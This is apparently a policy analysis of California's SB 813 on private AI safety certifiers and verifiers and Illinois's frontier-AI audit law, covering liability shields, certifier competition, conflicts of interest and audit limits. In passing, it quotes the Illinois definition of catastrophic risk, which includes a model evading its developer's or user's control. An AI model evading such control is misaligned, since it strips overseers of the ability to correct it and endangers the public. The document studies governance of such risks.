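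Twenty-one scholars and policy experts supported the bill in an open letter that Fathom (2025) published on April 17. The signers included two founders of modern AI research, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Hadfield. They argued that it is hard for ordinary agencies to regulate AI systems because nobody can forecast what the systems will be able to do or when, but that fast progress is no excuse for having no rules. They wrote that independent experts could set strong standards and revise them while remaining accountable to elected officials. Developers would join by choice, and the public could read the standards.

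The letter is significant partly because its signatories called SB 813 the best-designed model so far even though, as they wrote, many of them wanted further measures and disagreed about which. They argued mainly for adaptable, expert standards. They mentioned "certain legal protections" as a benefit for developers but did not argue that the protection had to be a complete defense, so most of what they said was compatible with a weaker version. The March text fell short of the letter on one point, since it did not explicitly require publication of the standards.

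Hadfield's support is a little surprising, because her scheme relies on government to set outcomes, and SB 813 set none. The bill had no maximum accident rate or list of things a model must never do, only the phrase "acceptable mitigation of risk", which the Attorney General would have had to interpret for each application.

### One crash under three legal rules

The legal protection drew the most opposition, and the committee's example of self-driving cars helps explain why. In it, a developer obtains a certificate for a driving application. A company buys the application for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and keeps the cars on the road until one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue the fleet operator, the developer and perhaps the MRO.

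| Whom the family sues | Ordinary negligence | Affirmative defense (March text) | Rebuttable presumption (May text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator | The family wins if it proves that the operator was careless and caused the death | The operator wins by showing the certificate, unless its misconduct was intentional | Same as ordinary negligence |
| Developer | The family wins if it proves that the developer was careless and caused the death | The developer wins by showing the certificate, unless its misconduct was intentional | The court assumes reasonable care until the family brings evidence against it |
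| MRO | The family must first show that the MRO owed strangers a duty of care | The MRO could apparently rely on its own certificate | Same as ordinary negligence |

Under ordinary negligence, the operator's knowledge of the faults is the family's best evidence, and the certificate would probably not outweigh it.

Under the affirmative defense, that evidence hardly matters. The family would presumably argue that sending out cars with known faults was intentional misconduct, but even a reckless company does not intend a death if it hopes nobody gets hurt. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts concluded that the family could not hold either company liable. Ball's proposal would have left reckless and grossly negligent developers exposed to liability, so the bill gave developers more protection on this point.

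The operator had also done nothing to earn the protection, since the MRO would have examined the developer's work and might not have known who the operator was. The analysts saw a further danger that companies using a certified product would avoid looking for faults in it, because they could hardly be guilty of intentional harm if they knew of none.

Suppose that repairing the cars would cost the operator $3 million, and that leaving them unrepaired carries a 10 percent chance of a death for which a court would award $50 million. Under ordinary negligence, the operator faces expected damages of $5 million, so it saves $2 million by making the repairs. Under the affirmative defense, it faces no damages and saves $3 million by not making them. It might still repair the cars to protect its reputation or its permit to operate, but it would no longer need to do so to avoid damages.

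The March text also did not specify which defendants could use the defense. It applied in any lawsuit over injury or damage caused by a certified product, so read literally, it would have protected an MRO that had certified the driving system carelessly. The analysts thought that the Attorney General, who had designated the MRO, might be the only party left for the family to sue.

The rebuttable presumption changed most of this. It protected only developers, so the fleet operator would have had the same reason to make the repairs as it has now. A plaintiff with enough evidence to win an ordinary negligence case against the developer would almost always have overcome the presumption too. Unlike the affirmative defense, the presumption did not cover claims that do not depend on carelessness, such as strict liability for a defective product, because it presumed only reasonable care.

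For the same reason, the presumption was worth much less to a developer. It might have helped in settlement talks or in a case where neither side had much evidence, but it probably would not have persuaded developers to pay for an audit and accept heightened care. In a voluntary scheme, an MRO can improve safety only if developers choose to use it.

### Whether a certified developer would stay careful

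Each side accused the other of encouraging companies to do only what was required. Freedman said in the podcast that companies treat rules from above as a minimum and hand them to a compliance department, while the rest of the business carries on as before. He thought developers would aim higher if independent experts told them what good practice was. The committee's analysts made the same complaint about certificates, describing the vetoed SB 1047 as a floor for developers' conduct and SB 813 as a ceiling.

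Supporters could answer that the requirements were meant to be high and to keep rising. An MRO had to verify heightened care, audit products after release and decertify those that no longer met its requirements, so a developer that ignored a new danger risked losing its protection. This is a real incentive if the MRO finds the danger. But under ordinary negligence law, anyone who is injured can sue and obtain the developer's internal documents through the court. The affirmative defense would have given injured people much less reason to sue, leaving the public dependent on the MRO to discover what the developer had known.

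The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts already take good safety standards into account, so the shield would matter most when an MRO's standards were poor. Fathom replied that lawsuits come after the injury and settle one dispute at a time, and that the judges and juries who decide them are rarely AI experts. With an MRO, a developer would know the standard before it released a model. That predictability is valuable, but the developer would have gained it by transferring the risk of a bad standard to injured people. A rule that only told courts to consider certification would have given developers less certainty but let injured people keep their claims.

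Leicht raised a different objection, that developers have a reason to seek certification only while liability law is unpredictable, so a state that depended on certification would have less reason to clarify the law. He also doubted that lawsuits frighten people who believe they are about to transform the world and become immensely rich. Private certifiers could not stop a company run by such people from releasing a dangerous model. That is true of the certifiers under SB 813, though the bill would not have removed any power the state already had to stop a release.

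### Competition among a handful of certifiers

Fathom told the governor's panel that developers could leave an MRO whose standards they found burdensome and join a competitor. MROs would therefore look for ways to support innovation "lest they be undercut by competing MROs". The committee's analysts described almost the same process as a race to the bottom, in which MROs lower their standards to attract clients.

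The right description depends on what an MRO would cut. It might drop a duplicated test or finish an audit in three weeks instead of three months, which would benefit developers without harming the public. It might also drop a test that its clients kept failing. Developers would welcome either change, so only the Attorney General could have discouraged the harmful one.

Fathom relied on revocation to do this. But the legal protection depended on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury, so revoking an MRO's designation after a crash would not have removed its client's defense in the lawsuit over that crash. The developer would have lost protection only for later injuries, which is the weaker version of the threat in the earlier example of a strict and a lax certifier. The bill did not specify what would happen to the MRO's other certificates, although its definition of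 an MRO as a designated body suggests they would have lost their legal value.

Fathom's estimate that only a handful of organizations could qualify also weakens its argument about competition. With two or three MROs, a developer would have had little choice, and the Attorney General might have hesitated to revoke the designation of one that certified half the industry. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Hadfield and Freedman, pressed them on what would stop companies from choosing the most permissive certifier. He came away optimistic, provided that technically skilled organizations took the role, but concluded that any such system depends on people in key positions doing their jobs well.

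### Public power in private hands

The three advocacy groups also objected to handing a public function to private bodies at all. They thought legislators should require safety from AI companies directly, as they do from makers of other dangerous products. If the Legislature did delegate, the groups wanted it to at least define "acceptable mitigation of risk" and "independence" itself. The bill left these broad phrases for the Attorney General to interpret and gave MROs wide discretion over whom to certify.

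Supporters stressed that the scheme was voluntary, because a developer could ignore MROs and remain under ordinary law. That is a fair point about developers, but the pedestrian in the committee's example had no such choice. Under the March text, her family would have lost its claim because of a private organization's decision.

Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* gave the bill cautious support from a free-market position but warned that MROs could gain power over developers. It cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA for expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight. An MRO would have less power than FINRA, because a developer that lost its certificate could keep selling its model. Its power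 would become more like FINRA's if developers came to need certificates because insurers or large customers required them.

The Attorney General's office also needed to know enough to supervise these bodies, and critics doubted that it did. If AI moves too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate, as the academics' letter suggests, an office of lawyers may not be able to tell a good evaluation plan from one that is only well written. Leicht feared that officials would fall further behind, because a government that leaves the work to private bodies has less reason to hire experts and keep up with the technology. He did not reject private governance, but he wanted the state to build its own expertise alongside it.

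The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted more industry involvement, while the advocacy groups wanted less. TechNet warned that academic evaluators might focus on companies' public disclosures and overlook internal work such as risk testing and product-specific safeguards. It pointed out that California's air quality and motor vehicle agencies had worked successfully with established standards bodies. The Chamber complained that the bill excluded industry from MROs, even though companies would have to apply the MROs' requirements to many different products.

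Supporters of SB 813 disagreed on whether industry representatives would take part. Senator McNerney's office described panels of "AI experts and academics", while the academics' letter and Fathom's response to the governor's panel both said that industry representatives would be included. The March text supported either reading, because it required the Attorney General to consider independence but did not specify who could sit on a board. Engineers from AI companies would know things that outsiders do not, but they would also be judging the products of their employers or competitors. The bill could have let them advise on standards while excluding them from decisions about particular certificates, but it did not make that distinction.

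### The April amendments and the end of the 2025 bill

By the hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney had agreed to amend the bill, and the committee approved it with those changes, 10 to 0. The May 1 text replaced the affirmative defense with the rebuttable presumption, which met most of the consumer attorneys' objection and restored the fleet operator's reason to act on known faults. It also clarified that MROs would certify specific models and applications.

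Another amendment required the Attorney General, with input from interested groups, to adopt regulations setting minimum requirements for plans. These regulations could have supplied the objective criteria the Chamber had asked for. They would also have softened the ban on modifying plans, because the office could have announced in advance what a plan must contain and refused any that fell short. But the office would still have needed staff who knew what to require.

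The Attorney General would also have had to write conflict-of-interest rules. At a minimum, these would have required MROs to report on their boards and donors and disclose their income from certification. This partly met the objection that MROs audited their own independence, though disclosure reveals a conflict to a supervisor without removing it. The amendment allowed stricter rules, such as a limit on income from any one developer or a ban on contingent fees, but did not require them.

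The office could now charge applicants and MROs fees to cover its reasonable costs. This partly met the objection about resources, but the money would have come from the bodies the office supervised, and with only a handful of them to share the costs, the fees might have been high. In its analysis, the California Senate Appropriations Committee still described the cost to the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, as "unknown, potentially significant". The committee also expected the presumption to make some trials longer, at about $10,500 per day in court.

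The amendments left several provisions unchanged. The MRO still audited its own board and funding each year, the Attorney General still had to designate at least one applicant, and the grounds for revocation kept their qualifying words. The Chamber had wanted a more technical agency to take over the Attorney General's role, but the amendments did not make that change. They also did not settle whether industry could be part of an MRO.

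On May 12 the Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together. The committee held the bill there on May 23. Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), gives no reason.

Fathom planned a second attempt. In October 2025, Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined bill would return the next year with a different type of legal protection, and that he expected similar bills in two other states soon. He said that certification would not remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". The certifiers were now called independent verification organizations, and under the plan their certification would still have given companies some protection from lawsuits. California's 2026 law kept the new name but did not include that protection.

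## California's 2026 laws: designated verifiers without certificates

When Senator McNerney revived SB 813 on January 5, 2026, he kept the certificate but left out the legal protection that was supposed to make developers want it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that collects the bill's versions, votes and official analyses, shows that he then removed the certificate in June and the supervising commission in August. The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9 allows a state agency to recognize a private body as a competent and independent assessor of AI, but does not require anyone to hire one.

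| | January 2026 | June and July 2026 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates IVOs | A new state commission | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | The Government Operations Agency |
| Who sets the safety standard | Each IVO, in a plan the commission approves | The commission, at two levels | Each IVO proposes its own methods |
| What the IVO does | Certifies models and applications | Assesses whether systems go well beyond the law | Assesses the risks of systems |
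| Effect in a lawsuit | None specified | From July, an audit is relevant but not conclusive | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Role of AI companies | Their employees cannot be commissioners | Two of seven commission seats | Seats in advisory working groups |

### The January text: a commission and certificates

The January text would have transferred the Attorney General's role to a new eight-member California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have been the Attorney General, the state's director of emergency services and six people appointed by the governor, including an expert on frontier models and representatives of workers and civil society. Members would have needed experience in AI technology or policy, which partly answered the complaint that an office of lawyers could not tell a good testing plan from a bad one.

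Under the conflict-of-interest rules, commissioners could not work for a company that developed or deployed AI, or own shares in an AI developer except through a fund. They also could not take a job with an IVO for a year after leaving. The pay was $100 a day. An engineer with inside knowledge of frontier models would probably have had to give up a salary and a large shareholding to serve, so the commission might have struggled to recruit one.

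Applicants had to submit a more demanding plan than in 2025. For each risk it meant to verify, an applicant had to propose a definition of acceptable risk, a way of measuring it, and target levels with supporting data. For example, an IVO for medical chatbots might have proposed that a chatbot give dangerous advice in at most one in 10,000 test conversations. The commission could have compared that target with a rival applicant's. But it could not modify a plan, so it would have had to accept or reject the targets that private applicants proposed, whereas in Hadfield and Clark's scheme government sets the targets.

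Developers had less reason to want the certificate now that it had no effect in court. TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Fathom, still the sponsor, compared IVOs with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Only LEED involves certificates. The accounting board writes rules and leaves the auditing to others, and the institute is a federal agency. LEED shows that buyers may want a voluntary certificate, but a building's owner can also check its energy use on a meter, while a company that buys an AI model has no comparable way to measure the model's risks.

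The Senate passed this version on January 27 by 31 votes to 7. The Consumer Attorneys of California were still listed as opponents, although it no longer contained the liability shield they had fought in 2025.

### Two levels of standards

On June 16 McNerney rewrote the bill in the Assembly. IVOs would no longer certify anything. The commission, now with seven members and attached to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency, would write standards itself instead of approving private plans.

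It would have written standards at two levels. A minimum compliance standard would have helped an auditor decide whether an AI system met California law. An advanced safety standard would have helped an IVO decide whether the system substantially exceeded the law and followed the best current practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors".

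California already requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Under a minimum standard, an auditor might have checked that the protocol existed and that the chatbot gave out a crisis hotline number. Under an advanced standard, an IVO might have tested whether the chatbot detected hints of suicide that a user gave over several weeks without using the word.

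Although still voluntary, this version was the closest of the year to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, because a public body would have set the goals and private bodies would have checked whether companies achieved them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that supported the bill, described it similarly. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the higher standard because it would give careful developers a credible way to prove they had done more than the law required.

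In January, the bill barred members of the commission from working for AI companies. In June, it reserved two of the seven seats for companies that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The other members were an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the president of the state's accountancy board, and the Attorney General. The June version also dropped the limits on commissioners' shareholdings and later jobs.

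The governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wanted the Legislature to choose some of them so that no single branch of government dominated. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee the workers' representative. Other July amendments gave the accountancy board's seat to a practicing accountant with experience with AI, and required the commission to use objective, clearly defined criteria in its standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 11 to 2 on July 1.

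### Seven people and every industry

The California Chamber of Commerce said that it would oppose the bill unless McNerney amended it further. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough to judge safety standards for all the fields in which companies use AI, including health care, banking, transportation and scientific research. Established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts in specialized committees. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public notice, comment and court review. If they did not, companies might come under pressure to follow rules that the state had never formally adopted.

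The commission's seven members would not have had to rely on their own expertise alone. The bill told them to start from existing standards, consult outside experts and form working groups, and it let independent experts submit advanced standards for approval. Their job would have been more to review standards than to write them all. They would still have needed to recognize a flawed submission, and a commission with one academic and one accountant might not have spotted the flaws in a test for biological weapons skills.

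International standards, the alternative the Chamber prefers, may also be too slow. The Chamber itself says standards organizations reach consensus "over many years", so a standard might describe good practice for models that developers have already withdrawn.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested a compromise in which working groups would draft each standard, the commission would adopt it, and normal rulemaking procedures would apply. This would have made the standards better informed and harder to challenge in court, but slower to produce.

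Bodies within the state government also raised objections. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to cost the state an unknown amount, probably tens of millions of dollars a year, for outside AI experts, new staff and rulemaking. The host agency had existed only since July 1. The California Department of Technology, which already had to recommend updates to definitions in the state's 2025 frontier AI law, warned that two state bodies might give conflicting advice on the same models.

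### Six days in August

The Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on August 13, with the commission still in it. On August 24 McNerney removed the commission and both levels of standards and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, the parent agency of the Department of Technology. The later floor analyses do not give his reasons. Removing the commission resolved the Chamber's complaint about seven people, eliminated most of the cost, and addressed at least some of the department's concern about duplication. It also removed the only public body that would have written a safety standard.

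The new text went to the Assembly floor without another committee hearing. McNerney amended it again on August 26, mainly to change how IVOs could be paid, and on August 30 the Assembly passed it 67 to 6. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the same day, 37 to 0. None of the seven senators who had opposed the January version voted against the final one, which required much less of everyone.

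The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed the bill. It called a state scheme for verifiers premature, doubted that the bill would ensure verifiers were competent, and preferred international accreditation. Anthropic, Encode and Fathom supported the bill.

Several summaries of the law describe earlier versions of the bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text of the law, now Chapter 179, under a summary that still describes the commission. The Senate's final analysis repeats a 2025 estimate of what it would cost the Attorney General to designate MROs. An Assembly analysis of the last amendments says that IVOs must be financially independent, although those amendments removed the ban on financial dependence.

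### How an organization becomes an IVO

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO and, unlike the 2025 bill and the January text, does not require the state to designate at least one, so the agency can wait for a good applicant.

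An application must contain the organization's qualifications, information showing that it meets the agency's criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check its claims. It must also describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the organization proposes to use. This is much less than the ten-part plan SB 813 required in 2025. An IVO can replace an outdated test without asking permission if it reports the change. But the agency cannot hold it to a promised program of testing, because the law does not require one.

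In deciding whom to designate, the agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and explain the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- whether it has enough technical experts;
- whether it manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

The agency must judge all four "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". That phrase plainly covers a chatbot with a million users, but it may not cover a frontier model that its developer is still testing before release, and nothing in the law settles the point. Excluding such models would be unfortunate, since testing before release is the last chance to find a danger before the public is exposed to it. The agency could avoid the problem by asking applicants about testing both before and after release.

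The 2026 law requires the agency to base its criteria partly on existing standards and practices, and to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. State officials decide who meets the criteria. The 2025 bill left open whether industry could be part of an MRO.

### Market-rate fees and repeat customers

The law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the contract cannot make the payment or its size depend on the result. A developer can pay an IVO $3 million for a three-month assessment, for example, but it cannot promise another $1 million for a favorable report or withhold the last installment after a critical one. The market-rate limit is presumably meant to stop developers from hiding bribes in inflated fees. It may be hard to enforce at first, because a market with three or four sellers has no clear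 going rate.

The bill was stricter for two days in August. The August 24 text defined an IVO as a body without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Read literally, this might have excluded any organization that relied on developers' fees, and the text provided no other source of funding. The August 26 amendments dropped the word "financial", added the rule on fees, and required the agency to consider whether an IVO ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgment.

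A ban on contingent fees does not remove the incentive to win repeat business. Suppose an IVO charges a developer a fixed $3 million a year, and its chance of getting next year's contract is 90 percent if it writes a mild report but 50 percent if it writes a harsh one. The harsh report then costs the IVO an expected $1.2 million in future income, even though its contract is legal. If that developer provides most of the IVO's income, losing the contract could also force it to lay off staff.

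The agency could address this in its criteria, for example by limiting the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer, or by requiring multi-year contracts that the developer cannot cancel because of a report. The law neither requires nor forbids such rules. Verifiers' independence under SB 813 therefore depends mostly on what the agency writes by 2028, much as it would have depended on the Attorney General's regulations under the amended 2025 bill.

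### What the agency will be able to see

The agency's suspension procedures must account for six kinds of failure: disregard of appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor recordkeeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that raises reasonable doubts about an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

This list meets some of the objections to the 2025 grounds for revocation. Under those grounds, the Attorney General could have acted against an MRO for failing to follow its plan only if the failure was systematic. The new law has no such qualification, so a single serious failure could be enough. The new list also adds cybersecurity, which matters because an IVO may hold a frontier model's secrets, or instructions for misusing it, on its own computers. The list does not mention harm caused by a product that the IVO assessed. A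 missed danger could still count as evidence of incompetence, but a careful IVO would not risk its designation merely because of an accident.

The annual report is less useful. In it, each IVO must give the agency and the Legislature a summary of its standards and methods, relevant changes to its governance or funding, and any changes to the information in its application. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency designates its first IVO in January 2028, the first report will be due in January 2029 at the earliest.

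The enacted law does not require an IVO's report to cover the results of its assessments. The January version required the IVO to report its combined results, the changes it had demanded, and whether companies had made them. Under the enacted law, an IVO could assess 20 models favorably and submit a complete report that mentions none of them. If the IVO's approval had become a formality, the agency would have to learn that from another source.

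An IVO may also redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the character of and reason for each redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Some redactions are sensible, such as removing details that would help someone get a model to design a toxin. But the right to redact also covers the copy an IVO gives the agency under the reporting rules, and the law does not expressly entitle the agency to see the unredacted version. The agency could ask for one in its application requirements or suspension procedures, and it would be wise to do so.

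### What a developer gets from an assessment

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The agency must publish a statement that its requirements and criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system or model. An IVO can write that a model seems acceptably safe, but the law gives that conclusion no official status.

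In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's self-driving car example shows the difference from 2025. If the pedestrian's family sues, the developer can tell the court about the audit. The family can answer with the engineers' memos about the fault, or argue that the audit never covered night driving. The court weighs all of this, with no presumption in the developer's favor. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California said the law already was.

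The clause does not mention IVOs, so an audit by an ordinary AI auditor could also count. Nor does it specify which standards the agency will have "identified". The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and its working groups will help identify standards, but the law does not clearly require it to publish a list of standards for auditing AI systems. The Business Software Alliance worried that the clause would create uncertainty and turn voluntary audits into something companies were expected to buy. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask why a developer had skipped an audit that its competitors had bought. Supporters of outside assessment might consider that pressure a benefit.

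In the earlier illustration of a strict and a lax certifier, a developer without legal protection paid a total of $13 million with the strict one and $17 million with the lax one. The 2026 law gives developers no such protection, which removes most of the benefit of choosing a lax verifier.

But the developer could also do the strict certifier's $8 million of safety work without hiring anyone. With the remaining $3 million of expected damages, its total cost would be $11 million. The strict IVO is therefore worth its $2 million fee only if it finds dangers the developer would have missed, or convinces customers and insurers of something they would not believe from the developer alone. Fathom expected companies to compete for verification for the market advantage. That could happen if hospitals and banks begin to ask for it. Otherwise, the developers most likely to hire an IVO are those that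 already take safety seriously.

Customers also need to see the whole assessment, but SB 813 does not require anyone to publish it. A developer could hire three IVOs and show customers only the best report. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each IVO, though honest and fairly competent, has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the developer has about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report. The agency could reduce this certifier shopping by requiring IVOs to disclose every assessment they begin.

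SB 813 also leaves access to the model to negotiation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a mandatory system under which evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could question the developer and expect reasonable answers. They would then publish a review saying whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions, and the developer could restrict little except the release of confidential information. SB 813 gives IVOs none of these rights. An IVO can refuse an assignment that gives it too little access, but a less careful IVO may accept it.

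### AB 1405 and the shortage of auditors

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. She and McNerney presented it and SB 813 as a pair. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final version does not have this condition.

California chose a register because several attempts to require audits had failed. An early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law. They also removed annual audits from a 2025 law on companion chatbots. Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill, one version of which had also required audits.

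The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups wrote in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". They argued that an auditor should be a professional with credentials, a duty of confidentiality, recognized standards to follow, and something to lose by doing bad work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who could perform them and how.

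Legislators do not want to require audits until competent auditors exist, but few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. The 2026 laws start with the auditors and leave the audit requirement to a later Legislature. This order is reasonable if demand follows within a few years, but otherwise California's register may list few auditors.

AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, whereas IVO designation is voluntary. It bans self-review, in which an auditor assesses its own earlier work. Without this ban, a consulting firm could design a developer's safety procedures and later audit them. The law also has a 12-month rule on former staff. Such rules address loyalties and job offers between auditors and their clients. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a personal reason to be lenient, even if the audit firm's fee is fixed.

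In June, SB 813 gave a commission seat to the president of the accountancy board, and in July it gave that seat to a practicing accountant instead. The August 24 version still listed accountants first among the people the agency should consult, but amendments on August 26 removed them from the list. The same amendments redefined a "covered AI audit" in terms familiar to accountants, changing it from an assessment of whether a system met the minimum safety requirements of state law to an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with the law.

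Anthropic relied on this distinction in its letter of support, writing that an AI auditor examines a company's controls, while an IVO has the expertise to assess an advanced model itself. Suppose a developer's safety plan requires it to test every new model's hacking ability and have a senior manager review the results. An auditor can confirm that the test took place and that the manager signed the report, but a developer that followed this procedure could pass the audit even if the test was worthless. An IVO could check whether the test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous level of skill, and run a better one if it was not.

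SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls for others. An organization that only tests models would therefore seem not to qualify. Yet another provision says that an IVO does not have to audit legal compliance to register. The Legislature apparently wanted to admit specialist testing organizations, but the agency will have to interpret the definitions generously to admit them.

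### Placing verifiers inside the developers

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 calls for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on subjects that include placing IVOs inside AI developers. SB 813 does not address that possibility.

An outside assessor usually sees only the model the developer gives it, and only while the contract lasts. A team inside the company could follow a model through training, watch how employees used it before release, and notice when managers shortened a safety test to meet a launch date. It could also check that the assessed model was the one released to the public. These are large advantages in overseeing frontier models, which can do harm inside a company's own systems before they are released.

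An embedded team would rely on the developer for building passes, computer accounts and daily cooperation. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Read literally, that could rule out an embedded team. A workable rule might allow reliance on the developer's facilities but forbid the developer to withdraw access, choose the team's members or delay its reports. The team would also need an outside employer and, preferably, pay that the developer did not control. Even then, team members who work alongside the engineers every day may find it harder to report that the engineers' model is dangerous.

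## Illinois and other states: required audits and voluntary verification

Illinois required AI audits before deciding who could perform them, the reverse of California's order. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. From 2028 it requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators in California and New York left an audit requirement out of similar laws even though advocates had pushed for it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

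### Which developers and which dangers

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers need an auditor, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that funded an equally capable model with investment rather than revenue would have to publish a short transparency report about the model, but would not need an auditor until 90 days after it first qualified as large.

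The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This excludes harm spread across many incidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

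From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other subjects, the framework must describe how the developer decides when a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models used inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

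The duty to hire an auditor can start on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

### How a weak plan passes

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, a duty to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are elsewhere, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with them.

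The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. Finally, it must cover the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people who worked on the audit, and their conflicts of interest, and it must include the lead auditor's signature.

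None of this requires an opinion on whether the framework is good. The Act lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets almost no minimum standards for them.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as a biological danger if it correctly answers at least 45 of 50 multiple-choice questions about handling viruses. The developer promises to run this test before each release, have a vice president review the score and an outside biologist comment on it, and add safeguards if the model reaches 45. A new model scores 41. The vice president signs the review, the biologist spends an afternoon on the results and sends comments, and the company publishes a summary and releases the model without extra safeguards. The auditor checks the test logs, the signed review and the biologist's comments, and reports that the developer has complied. The model might still be able to coach a novice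 through a failed experiment over several days, which the test didn't measure.

Suppose a more careful developer promises twelve tests, including one in which specialists spend 300 hours trying to get weapons advice out of the model. A contractor falls ill, and the specialists stop at 220 hours. The auditor might well call this a material deviation, and the Attorney General could then seek to penalize the developer for breaking its framework. The more careful developer would get the worse report, and its lawyers would probably tell it to promise less next year.

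The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a limited way to challenge a weak plan. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it did so in good faith and the statement was reasonable. If the first developer's own biologists had warned in writing that the test missed the model's coaching ability, and the company still announced that the risk was negligible, the auditor could report a violation. A company with a weak plan is therefore safest if it makes no strong claims about it. The auditor may also choose to criticize the plan, since the Act sets only the minimum contents of a report, although the developer is paying for the report and has not asked for that opinion.

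A developer can still release a model after an unfavorable audit report. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches such as skipping the audit or violating the framework. The penalties are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million about every half hour. The penalties apply to developers, and the Act has none for careless auditors.

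A good report gives the developer no legal protection. The Act creates no new right to sue, but it preserves existing ones, so a person injured by a model could still sue for negligence. As under California's 2026 law, the lack of protection removes much of the reason to seek a lenient assessor. A developer might still prefer one, because a harsh report would be public and could help the Attorney General build a case.

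### What the auditor, the state and the public can see

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model, both of which Anthropic's June 2026 proposal explicitly addressed. An auditor who wanted to rerun the virus test to check the score of 41 could argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary. The developer could reply that a model is not "materials", and the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute.

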